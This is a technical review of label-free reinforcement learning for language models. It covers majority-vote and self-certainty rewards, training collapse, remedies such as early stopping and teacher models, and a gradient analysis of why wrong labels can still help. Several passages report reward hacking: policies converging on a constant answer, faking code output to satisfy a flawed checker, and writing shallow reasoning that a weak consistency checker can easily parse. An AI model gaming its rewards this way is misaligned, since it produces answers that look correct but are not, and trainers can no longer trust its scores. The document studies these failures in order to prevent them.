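Training on small sets was stable even when the labels were bad. In one experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers to these problems were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six such problems one at a time, and the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right, which suggests that an update can change more than the answer it rewards.

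### Using the collapse to compare models

Some models train longer than others before collapsing. With majority-vote rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on reasoning examples remained stable. He et al. measure this difference with the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals their gold reward.

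The paper proposes using the point at which training collapses as a low-compute way to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with gold rewards. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain on AIME 2024. The timing of collapse predicted the gain better than a measure based on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Measuring it for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the gold-reward runs.

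Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between these two groups. He et al. say that the measurement requires no labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the gold reward. Without an answer key, the trainer would have to recognise the collapse by other signs.

### Letting the model check its own answers

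He and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement needs a reward based on something other than agreement or certainty. They tested one candidate, self-verification, on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding one is hard. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and that judgement was the reward.

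On 4,000 puzzles, this worked much better than an entropy-based reward for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the policy found wrong solutions that passed the check, but then recovered and remained above 0.5. True performance kept rising. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. Its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

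The result is encouraging for tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. It is weaker evidence about self-judgement in general, because a few lines of code could have checked every puzzle. A model that has learned a wrong rule for computing a gradient may well apply the same rule when it checks a derivation.

### How much exploration one problem needs

Another approach, called exploration, is to reward the model for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang used a mathematical model of training on a single problem to work out how strong this reward must be.

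Suppose the problem has n possible answers and answer i has probability pᵢ. The agreement reward for answer i is pᵢ, the chance that another sample gives the same answer. A second term, with strength c, pulls every probability towards 1/n (uniform smoothing). During training, the logit of answer i, the raw score that determines its probability, moves in proportion to

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S = Σⱼ pⱼ² is the chance that two samples agree. The first part favours common answers and the second favours rare ones.

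Now suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two parts balance when

c = (n / (n − 1)) · M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). If c exceeds this value, the leading answer can't hold its lead. At M = 1/n, where all answers are equally likely, the right-hand side equals 1/n. The values 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), which are 0.10 and 0.28 with ten answers, divide the range of c into three regimes.

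- **Below 0.10**, only collapsed policies are stable, meaning that a policy returns to them after a small disturbance. The answer that led at the start almost always wins and ends up with more than 90% of the probability.
- **Between 0.10 and 0.28**, both collapsed and spread-out policies are stable, and the starting point decides. A leading answer with 20% of the probability takes over unless c is above 0.18. At 40%, the figure is 0.27.
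- **Above 0.28**, only the spread-out policy is stable, and even a collapsed policy returns to it.

Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. But the spread-out policy in this model gives all ten answers the same probability, so this remedy erases anything already learned about the problem.

The boundaries also depend on the reward. With groups of 16 samples and ten answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of about 0.09 and 0.24 for rewarding each sample by the share of the others that agree with it, and about 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority vote. A strength that works for the first reward may be far too weak for the second.

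### A bonus for rare answers and its price

A bonus for rare answers can stop the collapse without making all answers equally likely. If N of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each of those N samples receives an extra reward of c·log(G/N), where log is the natural logarithm.

In a nearly collapsed group of 16 where 15 samples agree, each of those 15 gets a reward of 1 + c·log(16/15), and the remaining sample gets c·log 16. The lone sample gets the higher reward if c·log 15 is greater than 1, so c must exceed 1/log 15, or about 0.37. For a group of G samples, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

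This holds if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the nearly collapsed group, the majority-vote rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.24, so dividing by it increases the gap between the two rewards from 1 to about 4.1. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this larger gap, which raises the threshold to about 1.5. The threshold for keeping a still varied policy from collapsing is lower, about 1.1 with ten answers.

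Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. With eight samples per group, the predicted threshold is 0.51. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the eligible problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to under 2% in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division left 62–77% collapsed.

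The bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1, the accuracy on a single answer, from 48.1% to 36.5%. The untrained model's pass@1 was 35.4%, so the bonus removed almost all of the pass@1 gain from training.

Keeping the right answer among 32 samples is useful if another method can pick it out. Hwang and Hwang tried this with a separate model trained to score reasoning steps. It reached 56.9% accuracy when choosing from the samples of the model trained with the bonus, and 52.6% for the model trained without it. Choosing from the untrained model's samples gave 60.3%, so training lowered accuracy on these problems with or without the bonus. The chosen problems were unfavourable to voting, and results on a typical set could be better.

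### Stabilising the labels

The other remedies leave the reward alone and change when training stops, which problems it uses or who votes.

Early stopping is the simplest way to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on them. At that checkpoint, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak. For ten thousand gradient derivations, holding out 1% would mean labelling a hundred by hand. The measured accuracy would have a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The same labels can also be used to measure how often the majority answer is right, so early stopping is a sensible first choice.

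Shafayat and colleagues also computed all the labels once, with the original model, and kept them fixed. This removes the incentive for a constant answer, since a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only where the stored label is 1. Training became much more stable and did about as well as SRT. In another experiment, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Even when they chose the problems by the size of the majority, without using gold labels, the model did not collapse in three passes and came close to gold training on the full set. They warn that it might still collapse with longer training.

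Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, changed the source of the votes in two ways. In the first version, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, a slower-moving copy of the model, called the teacher, does the voting. After each step, the trainer updates its weights by

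teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · policy

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher therefore moves 1% of the way towards the policy at the first step and only 0.01% at the last.

Both versions were stable on MATH. On a 14,000-problem version of DAPO, the rephrasing version still collapsed, while the teacher version stayed stable over runs of about 300 steps. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO.

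| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2 | 71.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Rephrased questions | 75.9 | 73.8 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slower-moving teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Answer key | 85.1 | 83.6 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

On GSM8K, training on the teacher's labels worked better than training on the answer key. But the model's initial 26% on GSM8K probably reflects trouble with presenting answers rather than with grade-school arithmetic, since it solves 71% of the harder MATH-500 problems. On AIME, the performance gap recovered was 0.60 with the teacher and 0.29 with the plain vote.

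The teacher has to be updated throughout training. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues froze it, the accuracy of its labels barely changed during training, and a larger model scored 88.4% on GSM8K instead of 94.0%. The case for rephrasing is weaker, because on MATH, voting separately on the original and rephrased questions gave that larger model nearly the same scores as exchanging the labels between them.

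Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose CoVo, which replaces the vote with a score for the reasoning. A solution scores higher if its intermediate steps already point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other solutions. Once every solution gives the same answer, there are no other answers to compare against, so CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the solutions varied.

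Most of these remedies are compatible with one another, and they fail in different places.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Answers to a small sample of problems | The low ceiling: it saves the best checkpoint but can't improve on it |
| Fixed labels | One round of voting before training | Wrong labels, which stay wrong |
| Easier problems | A vote to rank the problems | Weakness on the hard problems it leaves out |
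| Rephrased questions | A model that rewords without changing the meaning | Mistakes that survive rewording; a constant answer still earns the maximum |
| Slower-moving teacher | An extra set of samples for every question | Mistakes the teacher shares; if the teacher collapses too, so do the labels |
| Bonus for rare answers | A strength suited to the group size and the point where the bonus enters | A wrong majority |

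The last entry follows from a proof by Hwang and Hwang. In their single-problem model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. Such exploration can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the most probable if it wasn't already.

### What to log during a run

Several signs of collapse require no labels:

- **The majority-vote reward.** A sudden jump is suspicious. A high value alone is not, since on the easy third of DAPO the reward settled at around 0.9 without a collapse.
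- **The KL divergence from the starting model.** In SRT, it jumped when accuracy began to fall.
- **The most common final answer across different prompts.** This tests directly for a constant answer. Some numbers are common answers anyway, so the trainer should compare the share with its value at the start.
- **The share of problems with a near-unanimous answer.** Hwang and Hwang count a problem as collapsed when one answer has at least 95% of the readable samples.
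- **The share of solutions with a readable answer.** Two of Hwang and Hwang's runs lost the answer format, which leaves few votes to count.
- **The length and entropy of the solutions.** Either can move in both directions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the majority vote shortened solutions, while an entropy reward led to repetition up to the length limit. Entropy fell in the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues, but the collapsed SRT model produced nearly random text before its answer.

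All of these measure how consistent the model has become, but a model also becomes more consistent when it is learning the right answers. To distinguish collapse from learning, the trainer needs to measure the accuracy of the majority answers on a small labelled sample. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' runs, this accuracy rose briefly under the plain vote and then fell almost to zero, while the teacher's labels kept improving.

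It also helps to read some solutions through to the last line. In one example from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the task was to find m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. The model trained on majority votes correctly found the fraction, 109/33, and wrote that m was 109 and n was 33, but gave the answer as 0.

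## Why wrong majority answers can still teach a model

Before it collapses, a model rewarded for agreement often learns to solve problems on which its majority answer was wrong. This is hard to explain by looking at each problem separately, because the vote on a problem only summarises the model's own answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that the vote therefore can't contain more information about the right answer than those answers do.

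Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DeepScaleR, a collection of 29,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Sampling the same model twice would produce such a switch by chance in about 7% of cases. Of the 68 majority answers that were right before training, only 3 became wrong.

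### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues explain this with an effect they call "Lucky Hit", which operates within a single problem. At the start of their training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were right, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched the gold rewards. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same pattern on AIME 2024 for a related method, with 17% of labels and 72% of rewards correct.

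An update can fail to help even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem. One is right, three share a wrong answer, and the other 12 are wrong in 12 different ways. Those 12, or 75% of the solutions, get the correct reward because they are wrong and lost the vote. But only the three that share a mistake have a positive advantage, and the right solution becomes less likely. Scattered wrong answers therefore can't explain how a model comes to prefer a right answer that lost the vote.

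### One update for many problems

Wilson and colleagues look at the whole batch instead. A GRPO update is a sum over prompts:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

Here B is the number of prompts in the batch, and gᵢ is the prompt gradient, the change in the weights computed from the rewards for prompt i. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so each gradient also changes its output on the other prompts.

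This effect is large. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one prompt's gradient changed the output on a second prompt more than half as much as an equal step along the second prompt's own gradient did. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. This measure of change grows with the square of the step, so the prompt's own share of the distance moved is roughly 3–9%, but the other prompts still account for most of it.

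In the first training batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct solution. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of these prompts. This effect came from the other prompts in the batch and was almost exactly as strong as it would have been with gold labels.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label therefore matters mainly through what it adds to the sum. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

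G_vote = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

The first part points in the same direction as the gold update. The coefficient β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. E is at right angles to the gold update. Its relative length, R = |E| / |G_gold|, is the misdirection. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, is

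cos = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Misdirection depends on whether the errors of different prompts point the same way. Let ρ be the average alignment between pairs of prompt gradients, which is 0 if they have no direction in common and 1 if they are identical. If a fraction ε of the prompts have wrong labels, then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of an error and of a gold prompt gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their alignments.

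Consider an example batch of 256 prompts, 40% of them with wrong labels. The example assumes no shrinkage, a length of 1 for every error and every gold gradient, and a gold alignment of 0.02. The gold gradients add up to a length of √(256 × 6.1), or about 39.5. If the roughly 102 errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of √102.4, or about 10.1. Misdirection is therefore 10.1 / 39.5 ≈ 0.26, and the cosine is about 0.97.

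If the errors are also aligned at 0.02, they add up to about 17.6, and the cosine drops to 0.91. The table shows the same calculation for other batch sizes.

| Prompts in the batch | Cosine with unrelated errors | Cosine with errors aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.93 |

In a small batch, the two kinds of error do similar damage. As the batch grows, unrelated errors add up more slowly than the gold signal, but aligned errors eventually grow as fast as it does. Aligned errors therefore keep the misdirection from falling below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.4 in this example. For a single update, the resulting cosine of 0.93 with the gold signal is close agreement, but the next batch probably contains the same mistake and pushes the weights in the same wrong direction again.

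### How close the two updates are

To compare rewards on identical solutions, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every solution and recombined these gradients under each reward. Even two gold updates disagree when they come from different prompts, so the raw cosine between the vote and gold updates is hard to interpret. They therefore divided the prompts into two halves and computed

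c = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between the vote update on one half of the prompts and the gold update on the other half. Y is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and Z is the cosine between their vote updates. Dividing X by √(YZ) removes the disagreement that comes only from the halves having different prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X is 0.834, Y is 0.842 and Z is 0.831, so the corrected cosine is about 1.00.

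| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B is still consistent with a floor like the one in the example.

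The alignment of the errors supports the explanation more directly. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on prompts where it was wrong. The errors had an average alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a purely random reward. The shared part of the gold signal outweighed the part specific to each prompt once a batch had roughly 40 to 50 prompts.

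These figures exclude prompts whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, because gold rewards produce no update on them. Majority voting often does produce one, since it can reward a common mistake when every solution is wrong. Including these prompts raised the misdirection in Qwen3-4B-Base from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, so the additional errors also seem to cancel in large batches. However, a real batch of 256 is noisier than the main comparison suggests.

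### Random flips and flips by a rule

If the account is right, the damage done by a given number of wrong rewards should depend strongly on what they have in common. Wilson and colleagues tested this on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They first flipped a share of the gold rewards at random, then flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward away from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest wrong ones.

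| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.97 |

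Flipping 10% of the rewards by length distorted the update's direction more than flipping 30% at random. Flipping 31% by length turned the update slightly away from the gold direction.

Randomly flipping each reward with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of rewards shrinks it to 40% of its length. Learning slows but continues as long as a right answer is more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely to earn it, wrong answers come to dominate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same limit from a simplified model of training.

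The learned reward model fell short of gold because it favours certain kinds of solution on every prompt. The shortfall is only about 11 degrees, even though its errors were slightly more aligned than those in the 20% length test. The damage therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment, as the factor s_e/s_g in the formula implies. Self-certainty did worse on the two Llama models, with adjusted cosines of 0.76 and 0.79.

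These comparisons cover single updates, but in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) followed whole training runs on decimal arithmetic, using a checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random noise slowed learning but hardly changed the final score. When the checker accepted any solution containing the word "Certainly", the score stopped improving too early. When it instead accepted any solution containing "python", the score fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write imitation code and make up the code's output.

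The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage.

Egashira and colleagues also found a shared error that did little lasting harm. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English delayed training, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A model can learn to avoid an error that withholds rewards, but rewarding wrong answers trains it to produce them. A majority vote that picks the wrong answer makes both errors, since it rewards a mistake and withholds the reward from the right answer.

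### What happens over a whole run

Even when each vote update points almost the same way as the gold update, the two training runs can produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each reward, on the same prompts in the same order. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.90. The accuracy of the 64-sample majority had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold, a PGR of only 0.26. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often, although it also corrected some wrong majorities.

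Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap, so noise within each update is an unlikely cause. Errors that persist between updates may be part of the cause. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The average was 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients. The runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas SRT peaked on DAPO after 400–600, so they can't show whether the errors still cancel as a model approaches collapse.

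Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report a more pessimistic result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as labels. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9% lower than when they trained it on correct labels, and no higher than when they rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. They argue that earlier studies found wrong labels harmless because many of those labels were actually right. In the data they rechecked, 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right.

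Two differences from majority-vote training explain some of the conflict. Zhu and Kang's labels never changed, and their model went through them three times. Wilson and colleagues tested outdated labels at step 20 by using votes from the untrained model. These votes were right on 33% of prompts, close to the 35% for current votes, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes. Outdated labels don't fully account for Zhu and Kang's result, since a weaker update should mainly slow training, and their model had stopped improving.

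The match with the box reward suggests that wrong labels may largely teach the model to finish and present its answer. An unreadable solution earns 0 whether the label is right or wrong, so every prompt trains the model to do this. In Wilson and colleagues' gold run, the share of readable solutions rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. But presentation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because their majority vote counts only readable answers and still became more accurate on new problems.

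### What each account explains

The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues applies to training on a single problem, where that problem's gradient is the entire update. If the majority answer is wrong, the model then usually converges on it, which is consistent with their single-problem experiments. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so the risk is greatest on the problems where a trainer most needs help.

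The batch account explains how improvement passes from one problem to another. It fits the finding by He and colleagues that training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved accuracy elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues don't analyse collapse, but rewarding a boxed 1 on every prompt is an error shared by the whole batch, so a larger batch would not average it out.

TTRL's largest relative gain, on AIME 2024, partly fits each of the two accounts. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues went through them 80 times. With 63% of labels wrong and the earlier example's other assumptions, a batch of 30 gives a cosine of 0.85 if the errors are unrelated. That is enough to learn from, but errors can accumulate over so many passes through the same problems.

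The accounts also lead to conflicting advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied prompts to keep the errors unrelated, but in He and colleagues' experiments only small, repeated training sets avoided collapse. Both could be right, since updates on a small set probably stop before the model collapses. On a large set, it is safer to combine fresh prompts with early stopping.

### Misconceptions and research questions

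Wilson and colleagues predict, but didn't test, that majority-vote training will fall furthest behind gold training where the same error recurs across many prompts, as with widely held misconceptions. All their data are mathematics problems with answers that a program can extract, and their full training runs use only one model from the Qwen family, which is known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

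Applying the prediction to AI research is an inference, which the gradient derivations can illustrate. If the model drops a minus sign in one paper and confuses two indices in another, these unrelated errors should largely cancel. If it has learned a wrong rule for normalisation layers, the vote will reward that rule in every paper that uses such a layer. A training set in which 30% of the labels contain unrelated errors could therefore be safer than one in which 10% contain the same misconception.

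Research judgements may be more exposed to this problem. For example, a model might have learned that a sycophancy experiment only needs to measure whether the tested model yields to pressure. Most of the plans it writes will then omit a test of whether the tested model still responds to evidence, and rewarding agreement among those plans would reward the omission each time.

The trainer can look for shared errors in the few hundred derivations already labelled by hand. Wilson and colleagues' comparisons used 151 to 636 prompts with both right and wrong solutions, so a few hundred labelled derivations may be enough to compute the corrected cosine. A simpler check is to sort the wrong majority answers by cause. If many come from the same rule, the trainer should correct those labels or leave out the affected papers, even if the overall error rate looks acceptable.

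## Measuring agreement when answers are free text

Two correct gradient derivations can end in the same formula, but if a policy writes eight 1,000-word plans for a sycophancy experiment, no two will be identical. In a vote, each plan would match only itself, so all eight would get the same reward and every advantage would be zero. Essays and proofs have the same problem, since even two correct proofs may not share a sentence. Many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting, as He and colleagues note, so the trainer has to define what counts as agreement before rewarding it.

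### Clustering answers by meaning

The definition closest to a vote counts two answers as the same if they mean the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use it in Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which works as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs for a question.
2. Compare each output with one member of every existing cluster. If a small comparison model judges that the two mean the same, add the output to that cluster. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
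3. Give each output a reward equal to its cluster's share of the group.
4. Compute the advantages and update the policy, as in GRPO.

The reward is the agreement fraction from short-answer voting, except that outputs count as agreeing if they mean the same. EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy H is between two thresholds. Above the upper one, the model is too uncertain for the largest cluster to be reliable, and below the lower one, more training risks overconfidence. H applies the entropy formula from the certainty rewards to the clusters' shares of the group. For eight outputs, H is 0 if they all mean the same, about 1.21 if they form clusters of four, two, one and one, and 2.08 if they all differ.

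Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 questions from many fields and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model size | No training | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7 billion | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
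| 14 billion | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, EMPO recovered 80% of the gap between the untrained model and GRPO. But giving the untrained model five worked examples closed much of that gap, and EMPO recovered 43% of what remained. The smallest model did slightly better with worked examples than with EMPO. Much of the gain probably comes from learning how to present an answer.

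The answers in this experiment were also much shorter than a research plan. The comparison model received only the final answer from each output, and the training set excluded questions with reference answers longer than 128 characters or with the word "prove" or "proof". EMPO's results therefore show that agreement can work when a short answer can be worded in many ways, but they provide little evidence about essays or proofs.

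With longer answers, such as research plans, it is unclear how similar two must be to count as the same. If two plans must match in every detail, each forms its own cluster, and if they only need to share a topic, they all form one. Either way, every plan gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. With an intermediate standard, plan A may match B and B may match C while A and C differ, so the clusters depend on the order in which the plans are compared. The trainer could cluster on one part of the plan, such as the control condition, but would then have to know which part matters.

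### How good the comparison model must be

The comparison model's mistakes enter the reward even though it doesn't judge which answer is right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues first used a 300-million-parameter model. It clustered answers poorly, and training suffered from frequent reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without giving better answers. They solved this by switching to a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to compare answers.

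In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of checker size in a related task. They trained models on multiple-choice legal and medical questions with known answers, so their method is not label-free. When they rewarded only correct answers to the legal questions, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final choice rose from 7% to 31%.

They therefore added a consistency reward. A small model lists the options that the reasoning supports. The policy gets a penalty if the list doesn't match its final answer, or if the small model can't find a clear judgement in the reasoning. With the full method, which also reworks some of the training questions, 94.1% of responses on the legal test were consistent, compared with 69.3% under ordinary training. The share that was both correct and consistent rose from 45.0% to 54.4%, although plain accuracy fell from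 58.5% to 56.4%.

A checker model with 0.5 billion parameters detected only 21% of the inconsistencies that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 had identified. A checker with 1.5 billion parameters detected 40%, and one with 7 billion detected 94%. When Lin and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter checker to provide the reward, the policy wrote simpler, more superficial reasoning that the checker could easily parse.

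Even the 7-billion-parameter checker could miss a plausible shortcut, because recognising one may require knowledge of law or medicine. Lin and colleagues normally began with a short training stage that rewarded analysing the options one at a time. Without it, responses became much shorter and their quality fell. Shallow reasoning contains fewer claims that could contradict one another. A research plan could also pass a consistency check by leaving out details.

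### Writing a reference answer from several attempts

Instead of grouping the outputs, a model can combine them into one answer and use it to grade each of them. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, call this approach Compute as Teacher (CaT). For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample eight rollouts from the policy.
2. Give them to a frozen copy of the starting model, which reconciles them into a single reference answer. This copy doesn't see the original question.
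3. Have the same frozen copy write at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the reference.
4. Have a separate judge model check every rollout against every criterion.
5. Reward each rollout with the fraction of criteria it meets, then update the policy with GRPO.

For a question about mild hypertension, the criteria might include suggesting changes to diet and exercise, recommending seeing a doctor, and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. A rollout that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. The reference reflects agreement because the frozen copy is instructed to identify common themes and reconcile differences.

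Jayalath and colleagues tested CaT on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 healthcare conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. They held out 500 conversations for testing and compared three rewards: CaT's own rubrics, the physicians' rubrics, and a judge's verdict on whether the rollout was equivalent to the reference. The final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, all come from the physicians' rubrics and have a standard error of about 0.01.

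| Model | Before training | Self-made rubrics | Physicians' rubrics | Equivalence to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Jayalath and colleagues describe the self-made rubrics as performing similarly to the physicians' on two of the three models. On Gemma, the self-made rubrics did better, which is surprising because training on physicians' rubrics should help on a test graded with physicians' rubrics. They may have done better because a model's rollouts differ more on criteria drawn from its own answers, which gives GRPO more signal to train on.

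GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, which weakens the comparison. If it scores a certain style higher regardless of content, the policy could learn that style in training and score higher on the test because of it. Jayalath and colleagues anticipated one such problem and penalised responses longer than 750 tokens.

Agreement among the rollouts also accounts for only part of the gain. When the frozen copy of Llama wrote its criteria from the question alone, the trained model scored 0.34. More than half of the improvement from 0.29 to 0.38 therefore did not require comparing rollouts.

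Combining a model's attempts at a problem adds information. On the MATH-500 problems, Qwen scored 0.79 with a single attempt and 0.81 with a vote over eight. It scored 0.80 when it wrote a new answer after reading one attempt, and 0.85 when it read eight. On about 1% of problems, the combined answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. In one such case, the attempts contained different arithmetic slips, which a model can notice by comparing them. Comparison gives no such clue when every attempt contains the same mistake.

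CaT also stops improving the policy once the rollouts become similar, because the reference is then hardly better than a single rollout.

### Three plans with the same flawed control

Suppose a new training method fine-tunes a model on quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The policy has to plan an experiment to test whether this method reduces sycophancy, and it produces three plans.

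| Plan | Test questions | Pressure from the user | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | General knowledge | Suggests a wrong answer in the question | The original model |
| B | Medicine | Objects after the model has answered | The original model |
| C | Arithmetic | Claims to be an expert | The original model |

The control is flawed because fine-tuning both exposed the model to users' wrong suggestions and gave it extra training in answering quiz questions. The extra training alone could make the model more confident in its answers and less likely to change them. A better control would be a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on the same questions without the suggestions.

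If the trainer clusters whole plans, A, B and C probably form three clusters because their questions and methods differ. If the trainer clusters by control, they form one. Either way, they earn equal rewards, and nothing discourages the flaw. With CaT, the reference will probably also use the original model as the control, and one of the criteria may require this choice.

If we add plan D, which uses the better control, clustering by control gives A, B and C a reward of 0.75 each and D a reward of 0.25. Their advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so training makes the only sound plan less likely. If, under CaT, A, B and C meet all five criteria and D fails only the one about the control, the rewards are 1 and 0.8. The advantages are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap.

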